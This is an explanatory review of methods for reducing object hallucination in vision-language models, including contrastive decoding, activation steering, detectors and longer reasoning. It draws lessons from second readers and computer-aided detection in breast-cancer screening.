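CORAL works while the model is running, without changing its weights. Several better-known methods do the same by changing how the model picks words, adjusting its activations, or flagging doubtful words for removal. Users can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. None of these methods needs new training data for the model itself, so developers can test them quickly, but their gains need the same check for a shifted criterion.

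### Subtracting the expected answer

Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in 2023. VCD runs the model twice for each word, once on the image and once on a copy with added noise. The noise hides detail, so the second run should rely more on the language prior. VCD then subtracts the second set of logits from the first:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the clean image − α × logit with the noised image

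The constant α sets the strength and is often 1. *MAD* (2026), which presents a related method, explains that noise should greatly lower the logit of a word that depends on the image but hardly affect that of a word that comes from the prior. Suppose a model is describing a plate of broccoli and carrots, and the clean image gives "fork" a logit of 2.0 and "carrot" 1.8. If noise lowers them to 1.9 and 0.6, the new logits are 2.1 for "fork" and 3.0 for "carrot", so the model names the carrot.

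Subtraction can also give a nonsensical word the top score. If "Tuesday" has a logit of −5 with the clean image and −14 with the noised one, its new logit is 4.0, the highest of the three. VCD therefore keeps only words whose original probability is at least β times that of the top word. With the common setting β = 0.1, this plausibility constraint removes every word more than 2.3 logits below the top one.

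Two variants change the second run. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) uses the original image and adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative image tokens after the early layers.

### More hits and more false alarms

VCD's reputation rests largely on its results on POPE, the balanced set of yes-or-no questions about objects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared VCD with ordinary greedy decoding in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper reported accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, from which we can calculate the other columns if we assume curves of equal width.

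| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |

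VCD, a method meant to reduce hallucination, made the model more likely to say "yes" on both sets of photographs but did not improve discriminability on either. On COCO, the model had leaned towards "no", so the shift brought it closer to neutral and raised its accuracy, even though it nearly quadrupled the rate at which the model reported absent objects. On GQA, the model already leaned towards "yes", and the same shift lowered its accuracy.

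The fall in d′ on COCO might come only from assuming equal widths. One of Yin and colleagues' controls helps to check this by changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. This only moves the threshold, so the result is another point on the unaltered model's ROC curve. On COCO, the control was 89.6% accurate, better than VCD, with a hit rate of 83.8% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. If we extend the curve through the two points, the unaltered model would find about 88% of the objects present at VCD's false-alarm rate, compared with VCD's 85%. The subtraction therefore seems to have reduced discriminability a little, and certainly didn't increase it.

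Yin and colleagues trace the shift to the second run. Noise mostly made the model answer "no", whereas VCD relies on noise making it hallucinate. With only the noised COCO images, the model answered "yes" 28.2% of the time and was 76.7% accurate, which implies a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, lower than with clean images. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes the answer towards "yes". For example, if "yes" is 0.5 logits behind "no" with the clean image and 2.0 behind with the noised one, the new gap is 2 × (−0.5) + 2.0 = +1.0, so the answer changes to "yes".

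### The part that greedy decoding explains

Papers on contrastive decoding often use sampling, which is another source of apparent gains. Yin and colleagues describe a model that, when asked about an absent phone, gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint with β = 0.1 removes any answer with a probability below 9.12%, so the model always answers "no", as in greedy decoding.

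They therefore tested the constraint without the subtraction, using three models and the three kinds of GQA question. The constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.0 for full VCD, so it produced about two thirds of VCD's gain, less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim. But on adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 76.4% with sampling and VCD, and 80.9% with greedy decoding alone.

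Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, made the same comparison for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. The table gives the share of descriptions with at least one invented object.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
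| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the constraint worked better without the subtraction. Developers who want the variety that sampling gives could use the constraint alone and avoid a second run.

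### Does the correction track hallucination?

A useful correction should push the model away from "yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present. Bendre and colleagues tested this on the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes", of which about 260 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. They ranked the answers by how far each method pushed them away from "yes". For VCD, this ranking had an AUC of 0.523, with a 95% interval that included chance. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes".

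The AUC was higher for ICD (0.639) and SID (0.691), so the broader claim that these corrections carry no information about hallucination is too strong. Bendre and colleagues dismiss the two results because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the corrections. But only 7% of the answers were hallucinations, and at that rate even a real relationship with an AUC of 0.69 would explain only about 3%. A better objection is that SID's correction may only repeat information already in the model's original confidence. The model is usually more confident in a correct "yes", and high confidence can drop further when most of the image tokens are removed.

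Another control supports this objection. Bendre and colleagues replaced the correction with the same constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three methods did. They chose it on the test questions, but fitting a single number to 9,000 questions is unlikely to raise accuracy much by chance.

For descriptions, they replaced the correction with random noise of the same mean and spread and kept the plausibility constraint. LLaVA-1.5-7B then invented an object in 51.4% of descriptions, compared with 57.2% under VCD, and the noise matched to SID did as well as SID. The noise that replaced VCD's correction had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, too little to change most word choices, so this is close to another test of the constraint alone. Even so, the corrections VCD computed from the image were no better than random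 ones.

The layer-by-layer analysis covers one old model and one benchmark. Newer methods could construct a second run that does separate present objects from absent ones.

### Newer contrastive methods

Defenders of contrastive decoding can argue that VCD uses a poor contrast. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025) contrasts features from the vision encoder's last layer with features from its first, which capture little more than edges and colours. *CRoPS* (2026) subtracts several degraded runs, on the grounds that a single degraded run can't reproduce every source of hallucination. *Breaking the Illusion* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model, BLIP, to locate the relevant part of the image. It then adds the logits from a run with that part amplified and subtracts those from a run with it degraded.

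The reported gains are large, but some of the baselines seem weak. On random COCO questions, Tong and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.8%. Their precision and recall imply that d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.6, so the gain wasn't just a shift in criterion. But their baseline used sampling, and Yin and colleagues got 87.1% from the same model with greedy decoding on the same kind of question. Tong and colleagues' Molmo-7B baseline looks broken, because it found only 19% of the present objects, while a Molmo model of that size found 93% in the harder *ORIC* test.

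Jiang and colleagues report gains of up to 6.5 points over a baseline they call greedy decoding, but that baseline's accuracy on random COCO questions was 83.0%, about what Tong and colleagues got from sampling. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the new method scored 87.3%, 86.1% and 84.0% on random, popular and adversarial questions, 0.2–0.4 points above the 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% that Yin and colleagues got from greedy decoding. Some of the figures are also inconsistent, since the precision and recall given for the new method on random questions imply an accuracy of 94%. With the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, the gain on adversarial questions was 0.7 points. Neither paper's main results include a comparison with random noise of matched size.

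Although *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a critical study, it provides the best evidence for the defenders. It reports hit and false-alarm rates for four methods.

| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.4% | 8.1% | 2.05 | +0.37 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 1.99 | +0.27 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 2.08 | +0.43 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 2.13 | +0.28 |
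| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 2.18 | +0.38 |

AvisC, which builds its contrast from the attention that image tokens receive, found more of the present objects and reported fewer absent ones. Chen and colleagues attribute SID's gain to a tendency to answer "yes", but its discriminability also appears to have improved slightly, based on the calculated values. These gains are small and require extra computation.

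Chen and colleagues also propose a more direct test. It uses 2,000 photographs, each with five candidate objects, some present and some absent, and measures how far each candidate's logit falls in the second run. A contrast helps only if the logits of present objects fall further than those of absent ones. Some methods met this condition consistently, while others made strong corrections in both directions, which helps explain why a larger α improved some methods and harmed others. The test omits the plausibility constraint and scores every candidate at the same point in the text, so a general tendency to answer "yes" can't affect it.

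Fixing the text matters because contrastive decoding changes more than the names of objects. All five methods that Chen and colleagues checked produced descriptions with more adjectives, numbers and spatial terms. When they gave a model an opening with more descriptive words but no more objects, the share of continuations with an invented object rose from 20.0% to 31.7%, even at equal length.

### Steering the activations

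Activation steering acts earlier than contrastive decoding. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got their small gains on recoloured objects from two versions of it. For the simpler one, they took 200 pairs of pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two pictures in each pair. They then added a multiple of this average to the activations at every position while the model answered questions about 293 other recoloured objects. The second version used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, to strengthen 50 features linked to the visible colour and weaken 50 linked to the usual one.

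The gains were 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. The largest was in InternVL2-8B, where steering corrected 14 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Steering worked best in early layers. In the same model, the simpler version added 3.4 points at layer 3 but only 0.3 at layer 26, where the visible colour normally overtakes the object's usual colour. The researchers picked the best layer for each model from its results, so a new test would probably show smaller gains.

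Every test picture had an unusual colour, and the steering direction was the difference between unusual and ordinary pictures. Steering could therefore raise the score by making the model more likely to report unusual colours whatever the picture showed. To rule this out, researchers would have to steer the model on ordinary pictures too and count how often it called a yellow banana blue. The concern is realistic, because when Liao and colleagues amplified a direction linked to "above" and "below", the model improved almost as much when shown a grey rectangle as when shown the picture.

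### Flagging doubtful words

A program can also let the model write normally and use its internal signals to estimate which objects in the description are invented. One signal is how much the model attends to the image as it writes each word. This attention is higher on average for real objects, but *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that the average is misleading, because attention to the image falls as a description goes on and invented objects tend to come later. At most positions in the text, attention to the image was at least as high for invented objects as for real ones.

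HaloProbe therefore makes two estimates. One, g, is the chance that an object is real given only its position in the description and how often the description mentions it. The other, f, comes from the attention in each layer and head and from the model's confidence, after training on data balanced so that position and repetition can't give the answer away. The combined probability is:

p(real) = fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

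If the internal signals give f = 0.3, an object mentioned early (g = 0.95) has an 89% chance of being real, while one mentioned late (g = 0.6) has a 39% chance.

On descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe had an AUC of 0.935. Zohrabi and colleagues marked the objects it judged false and had GPT-5 edit them out. With greedy decoding, this had the following effects:

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | False share of mentions | F1 |
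|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.6% → 17.6% | 15.2% → 5.2% | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 4.3% | 74.6 → 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% → 16.6% | 8.7% → 5.1% | 74.5 → 75.7 |

These are much larger reductions than contrastive decoding achieved, and the baseline is greedy decoding. The editing also removed mentions of some real objects. The F1 scores imply that LLaVA's coverage fell from about 67% to 62% of the objects present, and Qwen3-VL's from about 63% to 61%.

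Much of HaloProbe's success comes from where and how often a description mentions an object. When Zohrabi and colleagues removed position and repetition, the share of edited LLaVA descriptions with an invented object rose from 17.6% to 37.4%. Removing the detailed attention signals instead raised it only to 20.0%. A detector that flags objects mentioned late and only once can be right on average while using little information from the particular photograph, and it will tend to delete a real lamp that the model happened to mention last. Zohrabi and colleagues also used CHAIR both to label HaloProbe's training data and to score the results, so the figures may partly reflect CHAIR's mistakes.

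*Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu et al., 2026) presents a detector that needs no training. The words of the user's request come after the image, so their activations can take in information from it. The detector applies the logit lens to these activations. If the model has written "fork", the detector finds the highest probability the lens gives "fork" at any word of the request, then combines it with measures of how closely the activations for "fork" match those of the request and the image. With the lens alone, using the request instead of the image tokens raised the AUC by at least 8 points.

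The full score had an AUC of 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO. On Objects365, which has 365 object categories to COCO's 80, the AUCs were lower, at 0.76 and 0.77. The detector added about 0.6 seconds to the 20 seconds Qwen3-VL took to write a description. But an AUC of 0.81 isn't high enough to delete words automatically. About 107 of every 1,000 objects that Qwen3-VL mentioned were false. If the scores for real and false objects follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the real objects would flag about 90 real objects and only about 50 false ones per 1,000 mentioned.

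Detection also gets harder as models improve. For RLAIF-V, the preference-trained version of LLaVA that invents far fewer objects, the AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.87. Training seems to have removed the easier errors first.

### Longer reasoning

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) tests nine ways of using more computation to produce an answer. The simplest is to tell the model to think step by step. The table shows how this affects accuracy on mathematics problems with diagrams (WeMath), spatial questions about everyday photographs (RealWorldQA) and the paired questions of HallusionBench.

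| Model | WeMath | RealWorldQA | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 → 65.4 | 70.2 → 65.9 | 72.0 → 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.0 → 73.1 | 69.7 → 67.6 | 75.0 → 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.8 → 74.4 | 69.5 → 72.0 | 73.0 → 76.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.0 → 79.4 | 77.3 → 74.6 | 74.8 → 78.1 |

Reasoning clearly helped with mathematics in three of these models, but it usually lowered accuracy on everyday photographs, though not in Qwen3-VL-8B. On HallusionBench, it lowered the scores of these two older models and raised those of all four Qwen3-VL models in the study, so its effect on hallucination seems to depend on the model's training. Repeatedly revising an answer was worse for the older models, and lowered the RealWorldQA accuracy of all three Qwen2.5-VL models by about 20 points.

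Later studies of models with a built-in thinking mode also disagree. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), turning thinking on raised the accuracy of all 13 open models on questions about images. Some of the models did 2.0–6.4 points worse with an empty thought than with thinking turned off, so a comparison with empty thoughts would have exaggerated the benefit. But in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking lowered the average accuracy of 12 open models from 29.2% to 20.2% on a task about volume and from 55.8% to 48.4% on counting a building's visible floors.

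One explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps when the answer follows from facts the model can put into words, and hurts when the answer depends on details that are hard to describe. This would fit Shahgir and colleagues' result with nameless squiggles. An early misreading can also make later steps wrong. *HopChain* (2026) found that perception errors were the most common failures in long reasoning, and that later steps could look coherent while building on a false observation.

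Models may also stop using the image as they write. Sammani and colleagues found that attention to the image was concentrated in a short period at the start of the reasoning and then faded. That alone doesn't show a loss of grounding, because the early words and their activations can carry the image information forward. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead measured dependence on the image by comparing the model's word probabilities with and without the visual information. They found that this dependence also declined during generation, and that hallucinations came in clusters. Some decline is natural, since the end of a sentence often follows from its beginning. The clusters are more worrying, because they suggest that one invented object makes the next more likely. Intervening early reduced the clustering without much loss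 of fluency.

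## Second readers: double reading, detection software and model checkers

A model that reasons for longer or revises its answer is still checking its own reading. Breast screening programs have long had a second person read the same image. Studies of second readers now cover hundreds of thousands of women and are a good guide to when a second model could catch a VLM's errors.

In independent double reading, two radiologists read the same images without seeing each other's conclusions. If they disagree, the programme can act on a finding that either reader reports, act only on findings that both report, or use arbitration, in which a third radiologist or a meeting decides. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German system, in which a mammogram goes to a consensus conference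 if at least one of two independent readers finds it suspicious. The programme recalls the woman for more tests only if the conference still finds the mammogram suspicious.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on an image, and a radiologist decides what to do about each mark.

### The arithmetic of a second reader

Suppose two readers each have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and their errors are independent, so one reader's misses don't help predict the other's. Both miss a given finding with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so at least one reports it with probability 0.96. At least one raises a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

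| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Either reader may flag | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Both readers must flag | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Arbitration looks best overall. The two readers disagree about 32% of present findings and 18% of absent ones, and the table is based on the assumption that an equally good third reader decides those cases independently.

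Real readers tend to find the same things difficult. If each reader still misses 20% of findings, but both miss the same 15%, the hit rate when either may flag is only 0.85. The second reader then misses three quarters of what the first missed. Arbitration can't recover findings that both readers miss, because nobody refers them.

A second reader may then be worse than none. If false alarms remain independent, the pair has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.19. One reader could reach the same false-alarm rate by demanding less evidence and, on the usual assumption of bell curves of equal width, would have a hit rate of 0.89. So a study that reports only how many extra findings a second reader caught hasn't shown that the second reader was needed.

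### Do two readers miss the same cancers?

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) gives counts that allow a rough test of independence. At a German screening unit, two radiologists and a program called Transpara separately read the mammograms of 15,356 women. Anything that any of them flagged went to a consensus conference, which led to the diagnosis of 115 cancers.

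| Readers | Cancers flagged | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 76.5% |
| Transpara | 102 | 88.7% |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 91.3% |
| One radiologist and Transpara | 111 | 96.5% |

If their errors had been independent, two radiologists would have found 94.5% of the cancers, and a radiologist with Transpara 97.3%. The overlap between their errors seems slight but may be larger, because the 115 cancers include only those that at least one of the three readers found.

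Lehnen and colleagues note that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers in earlier years, despite double reading. If the same was true here, there were about 150 cancers in all. The average radiologist would then have found 59% of them, and both radiologists would have missed 30%, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. The radiologists' errors therefore appear to overlap either slightly or heavily, depending on how many undetected cancers we add.

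Better evidence comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. If the program's misses were independent of the radiologists', the two percentages would be similar. The older version's figures were 87.1% and 45.0%, so the upgrade helped only with cancers that radiologists had already found.

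Some of the gap is unavoidable, because not every interval cancer was visible at the earlier screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 such cancers and judged that 41% had shown no sign of disease. A high score for the whole image isn't enough, because the software can mark the wrong place. It did so in 11 of the 46 cases and marked the right place in 16.

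### Why older detection software disappointed

In a laboratory study, *Computer-aided diagnosis of pulmonary nodules*, MacMahon, Engelmann and colleagues (1999) had 146 observers read 40 chest radiographs, first without CAD prompts and then with them. Accuracy improved in every group, from chest radiologists to people outside radiology.

Fiona Gilbert's English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), was also encouraging. Most of the 31,057 women in the trial had their mammograms read both ways, by two readers and by one reader with CAD. Of 227 cancers, double reading detected 199 and single reading with CAD detected 198. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% compared with 3.4%. Cardiovascular Business reported that, in a follow-up published in *Radiology*, each method caught cancers that the other missed, so two methods with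 similar totals can make different errors.

Results from ordinary American practice were worse. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven centres. That means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer.

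*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost the same. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways detected 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. The study found no sign of a benefit from CAD, though it was observational and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the subgroup.

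One reason for the contrast with the laboratory is that cancer is rare in screening. Half of MacMahon and colleagues' radiographs contained a nodule, so a mark was often worth a second look. Lehman and colleagues estimate that in screening, even if CAD helped radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women, it would also produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, and a radiologist who dismisses that many may well dismiss the useful one too.

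CAD could also make radiologists less likely to report findings it didn't mark. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which this happened with some kinds of visible lesion. A radiologist who drops a suspicion because the software didn't mark it is in effect following a "both must flag" rule, which lowers the hit rate in the example above from 0.80 to 0.64.

### The MASAI trial

Newer software learns what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms. The Swedish MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening with one such program, Transpara, or to standard double reading. Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about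 a tenth of the total. Radiologists could always see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious places, but only after reading the images without the marks.

The table covers the 105,915 women in the analysis. It combines the detection results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the two-year follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

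| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and detected more cancers than those in the other group, with no loss of specificity. The interval-cancer rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't establish a reduction.

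The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Detecting cancers that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

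The shares in the sixth row also depend on which cancers have been found. The AI group had about 420 known cancers and the other group about 355. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, though chance could explain some of the difference. If standard reading left about 65 cancers undiscovered, it detected about 62% of the cancers, not 73.8%. VLM benchmarks can overstate detection rates in the same way if their reference standard contains only objects that somebody noticed.

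MASAI didn't test an independent second reader. When two radiologists read an examination, the second could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region. The trial also combined the risk score, the marks, the choice between one reader and two, and an instruction to recall the riskiest 1% of cases unless they were obvious false alarms. It shows that this combination worked at one Swedish reading centre, but not which part was responsible.

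Other programmes may see smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pools three prospective trials, including MASAI, and estimates that AI raises the detection rate by 13%. The 95% interval runs from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase, so the pooled trials are compatible with no gain. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian guideline panel nevertheless found the evidence strong enough to suggest using AI to sort mammograms into single and double reading.

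### A third reader and a safety net

Lehnen and colleagues' study is a cleaner test of an independent reader, because the radiologists didn't see Transpara's results until the consensus conference. Adding the program to double reading increased the number of cancers detected from 105 to 115. It also sent 861 more cases to the conference and led to 149 more recalls.

The program and the radiologists tended to miss different kinds of cancer. Nine of the ten cancers that only Transpara flagged were invasive, and all nine were of a relatively low-risk type. Four of the 13 that it missed were triple-negative, a more aggressive type. Transpara flagged 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often distort the surrounding tissue without forming a clear lump, while the average radiologist flagged seven. These numbers are small, but a second reader helps most when its weaknesses differ from the first reader's.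 Reporting only the number of extra cancers found would hide that the program was weaker on some of the most dangerous ones.

Eisemann and colleagues studied a program that shows alerts only after the radiologist has made a judgment. If the radiologist calls an examination unsuspicious but the program rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the location. Among 260,739 women screened with the program, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher proportion than for the older software's marks. The other radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers anyway.

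After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the program, so this was not a randomized trial.

A second look can help even without a second opinion, if something directs the reader where to look. Krupinski and Borah, a radiology researcher and an executive at an eye-tracking company, describe an experiment in which six trainee radiologists searched 40 chest images for nodules, with 15 seconds for each. A computer then circled every place where a trainee's gaze had rested for more than a second in total, and the trainee looked again. Performance rose by 16%, with no increase in false alarms. It didn't change when the trainees looked again without circles.

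The circles marked only where the trainees had already looked, so they gave no information about the disease. This fits the finding that radiologists often look at a nodule for more than a second and still don't report it. Six trainees are too few to show how large the effect would be in practice, and the method can't help with a nodule the reader never looked at.

### When the prompt is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a program's suggestion over conflicting evidence. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a busy radiologist who sees that the software has marked nothing, signs the report quickly and misses a small tumour.

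Dratsch and colleagues measured the bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what was supposedly an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
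|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still did 37 points worse when the suggestion was wrong. The figures may overstate the danger, because a wrong BI-RADS category isn't always a missed cancer and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with.

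Later studies suggest that warning people isn't enough. Sánchez reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Reliance may also weaken skills. In one before-and-after study, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. That design can't rule out other causes, and Sánchez stresses that most of the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies.

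The harm a wrong prompt can do depends on when the radiologist sees it. The alert that Eisemann and colleagues studied appears only after a radiologist has found nothing, so it can cause a false alarm but can't lead anyone to dismiss a finding. The same program also labels some examinations "normal" in advance, and that label could lead a radiologist to dismiss one. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. They may have been quicker because the images were easier, and they still found 20 cancers in the examinations labelled normal. Without follow-up for interval cancers, nobody can tell how many they missed.

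### A program that checks the radiologist

*Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RADAR, which checks a chest X-ray for missed abnormalities after a radiologist has finished marking it. An object detector draws boxes around everything that looks abnormal. RADAR discards any box that overlaps one of the radiologist's and shows the rest as places to check again.

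The detector analyzes the image without the radiologist's marks, which RADAR uses only afterwards. But RADAR can't flag a false finding by the radiologist. It can also discard an abnormality that the radiologist missed. If the radiologist has drawn a box around an enlarged heart, RADAR will suppress any box around a nodule behind the heart.

In a test with 263 missed abnormalities, RADAR found 204, or 78%. Its precision was 0.44, so more than half of its suggestions were wrong. Using a classifier to filter out normal X-rays beforehand raised precision to 0.48 but lowered the share of missed abnormalities found to 69%.

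Vutukuri and colleagues simulated these misses by deleting a randomly chosen box from about 30% of the abnormal images. Random deletion removes obvious abnormalities as often as faint ones, so it makes the simulated reader's errors independent of the detector's, which real readers' errors are not. A detector trained on radiologists' boxes is likely to have most trouble with the abnormalities that radiologists also overlook. Similarly, models that check captions for errors find inserted errors far more often than real ones.

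RADAR's precision would also be lower in practice. The reported figures imply that it made a false suggestion in about a third of the cases with nothing to recover. If radiologists missed something on 4% of X-rays and RADAR performed equally well, only about 9% of its suggestions would be right. Vutukuri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how radiologists respond to RADAR. Judging by the history of CAD, that response could decide whether RADAR helps.

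### What a VLM's checker can see

A VLM could take the detector's place in a system like RADAR, or a second program could check a VLM's report. In both cases, it matters whether the checker examines the image or only reads what the first reader wrote.

| Checker | Does it see the image afresh? | Errors it is likely to share or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given only the report | No | Any plausible invention, and omissions |
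| Same VLM, in the same conversation | No | What it failed to encode, and claims it has already made |
| Same VLM, in a new conversation | Only without the first report in view | What it failed to encode |
| Different VLM | Yes | Errors that come from common expectations |
| Object detector | Yes | Anything outside its categories |
| Same VLM, given an enlarged crop | Yes, for that part of the image | Anything outside the crop |

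A language model that reads only the report can detect a contradiction, as when GPT-5 described overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal. Without the image, however, it can't check whether there was a fork beside the broccoli, and it will probably accept the claim because forks usually accompany plates of food.

In many VLMs, text that comes after the image can't change the image's activations, so a model asked "Are you sure?" in the same conversation works from exactly the same image activations as before. Its own report is now also part of the input, so it is like a second radiologist who reads the first one's assessment before looking at the image. This may help explain why repeated revision made some older models less accurate.

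A model that checks its own report in a new conversation no longer sees the report, but its encoder has the same limits. If the model never encoded a small nodule, asking again won't reveal it. A new question can still recover information that the model encoded but didn't report. For example, when models were asked whether a picture could answer a question, they rejected many questions that they had otherwise answered. Self-checking is therefore more promising for catching reporting errors than encoding errors.

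An enlarged crop gives the model new input. In Qwen3-VL, each image token covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a road sign 64 pixels square gets four tokens. Enlarged to four times the width and height, the sign gets 64. The gain is greatest if the original photograph has more detail than the version the model first received. A crop also removes much of the surrounding scene, including some of the context that suggests a particular object.

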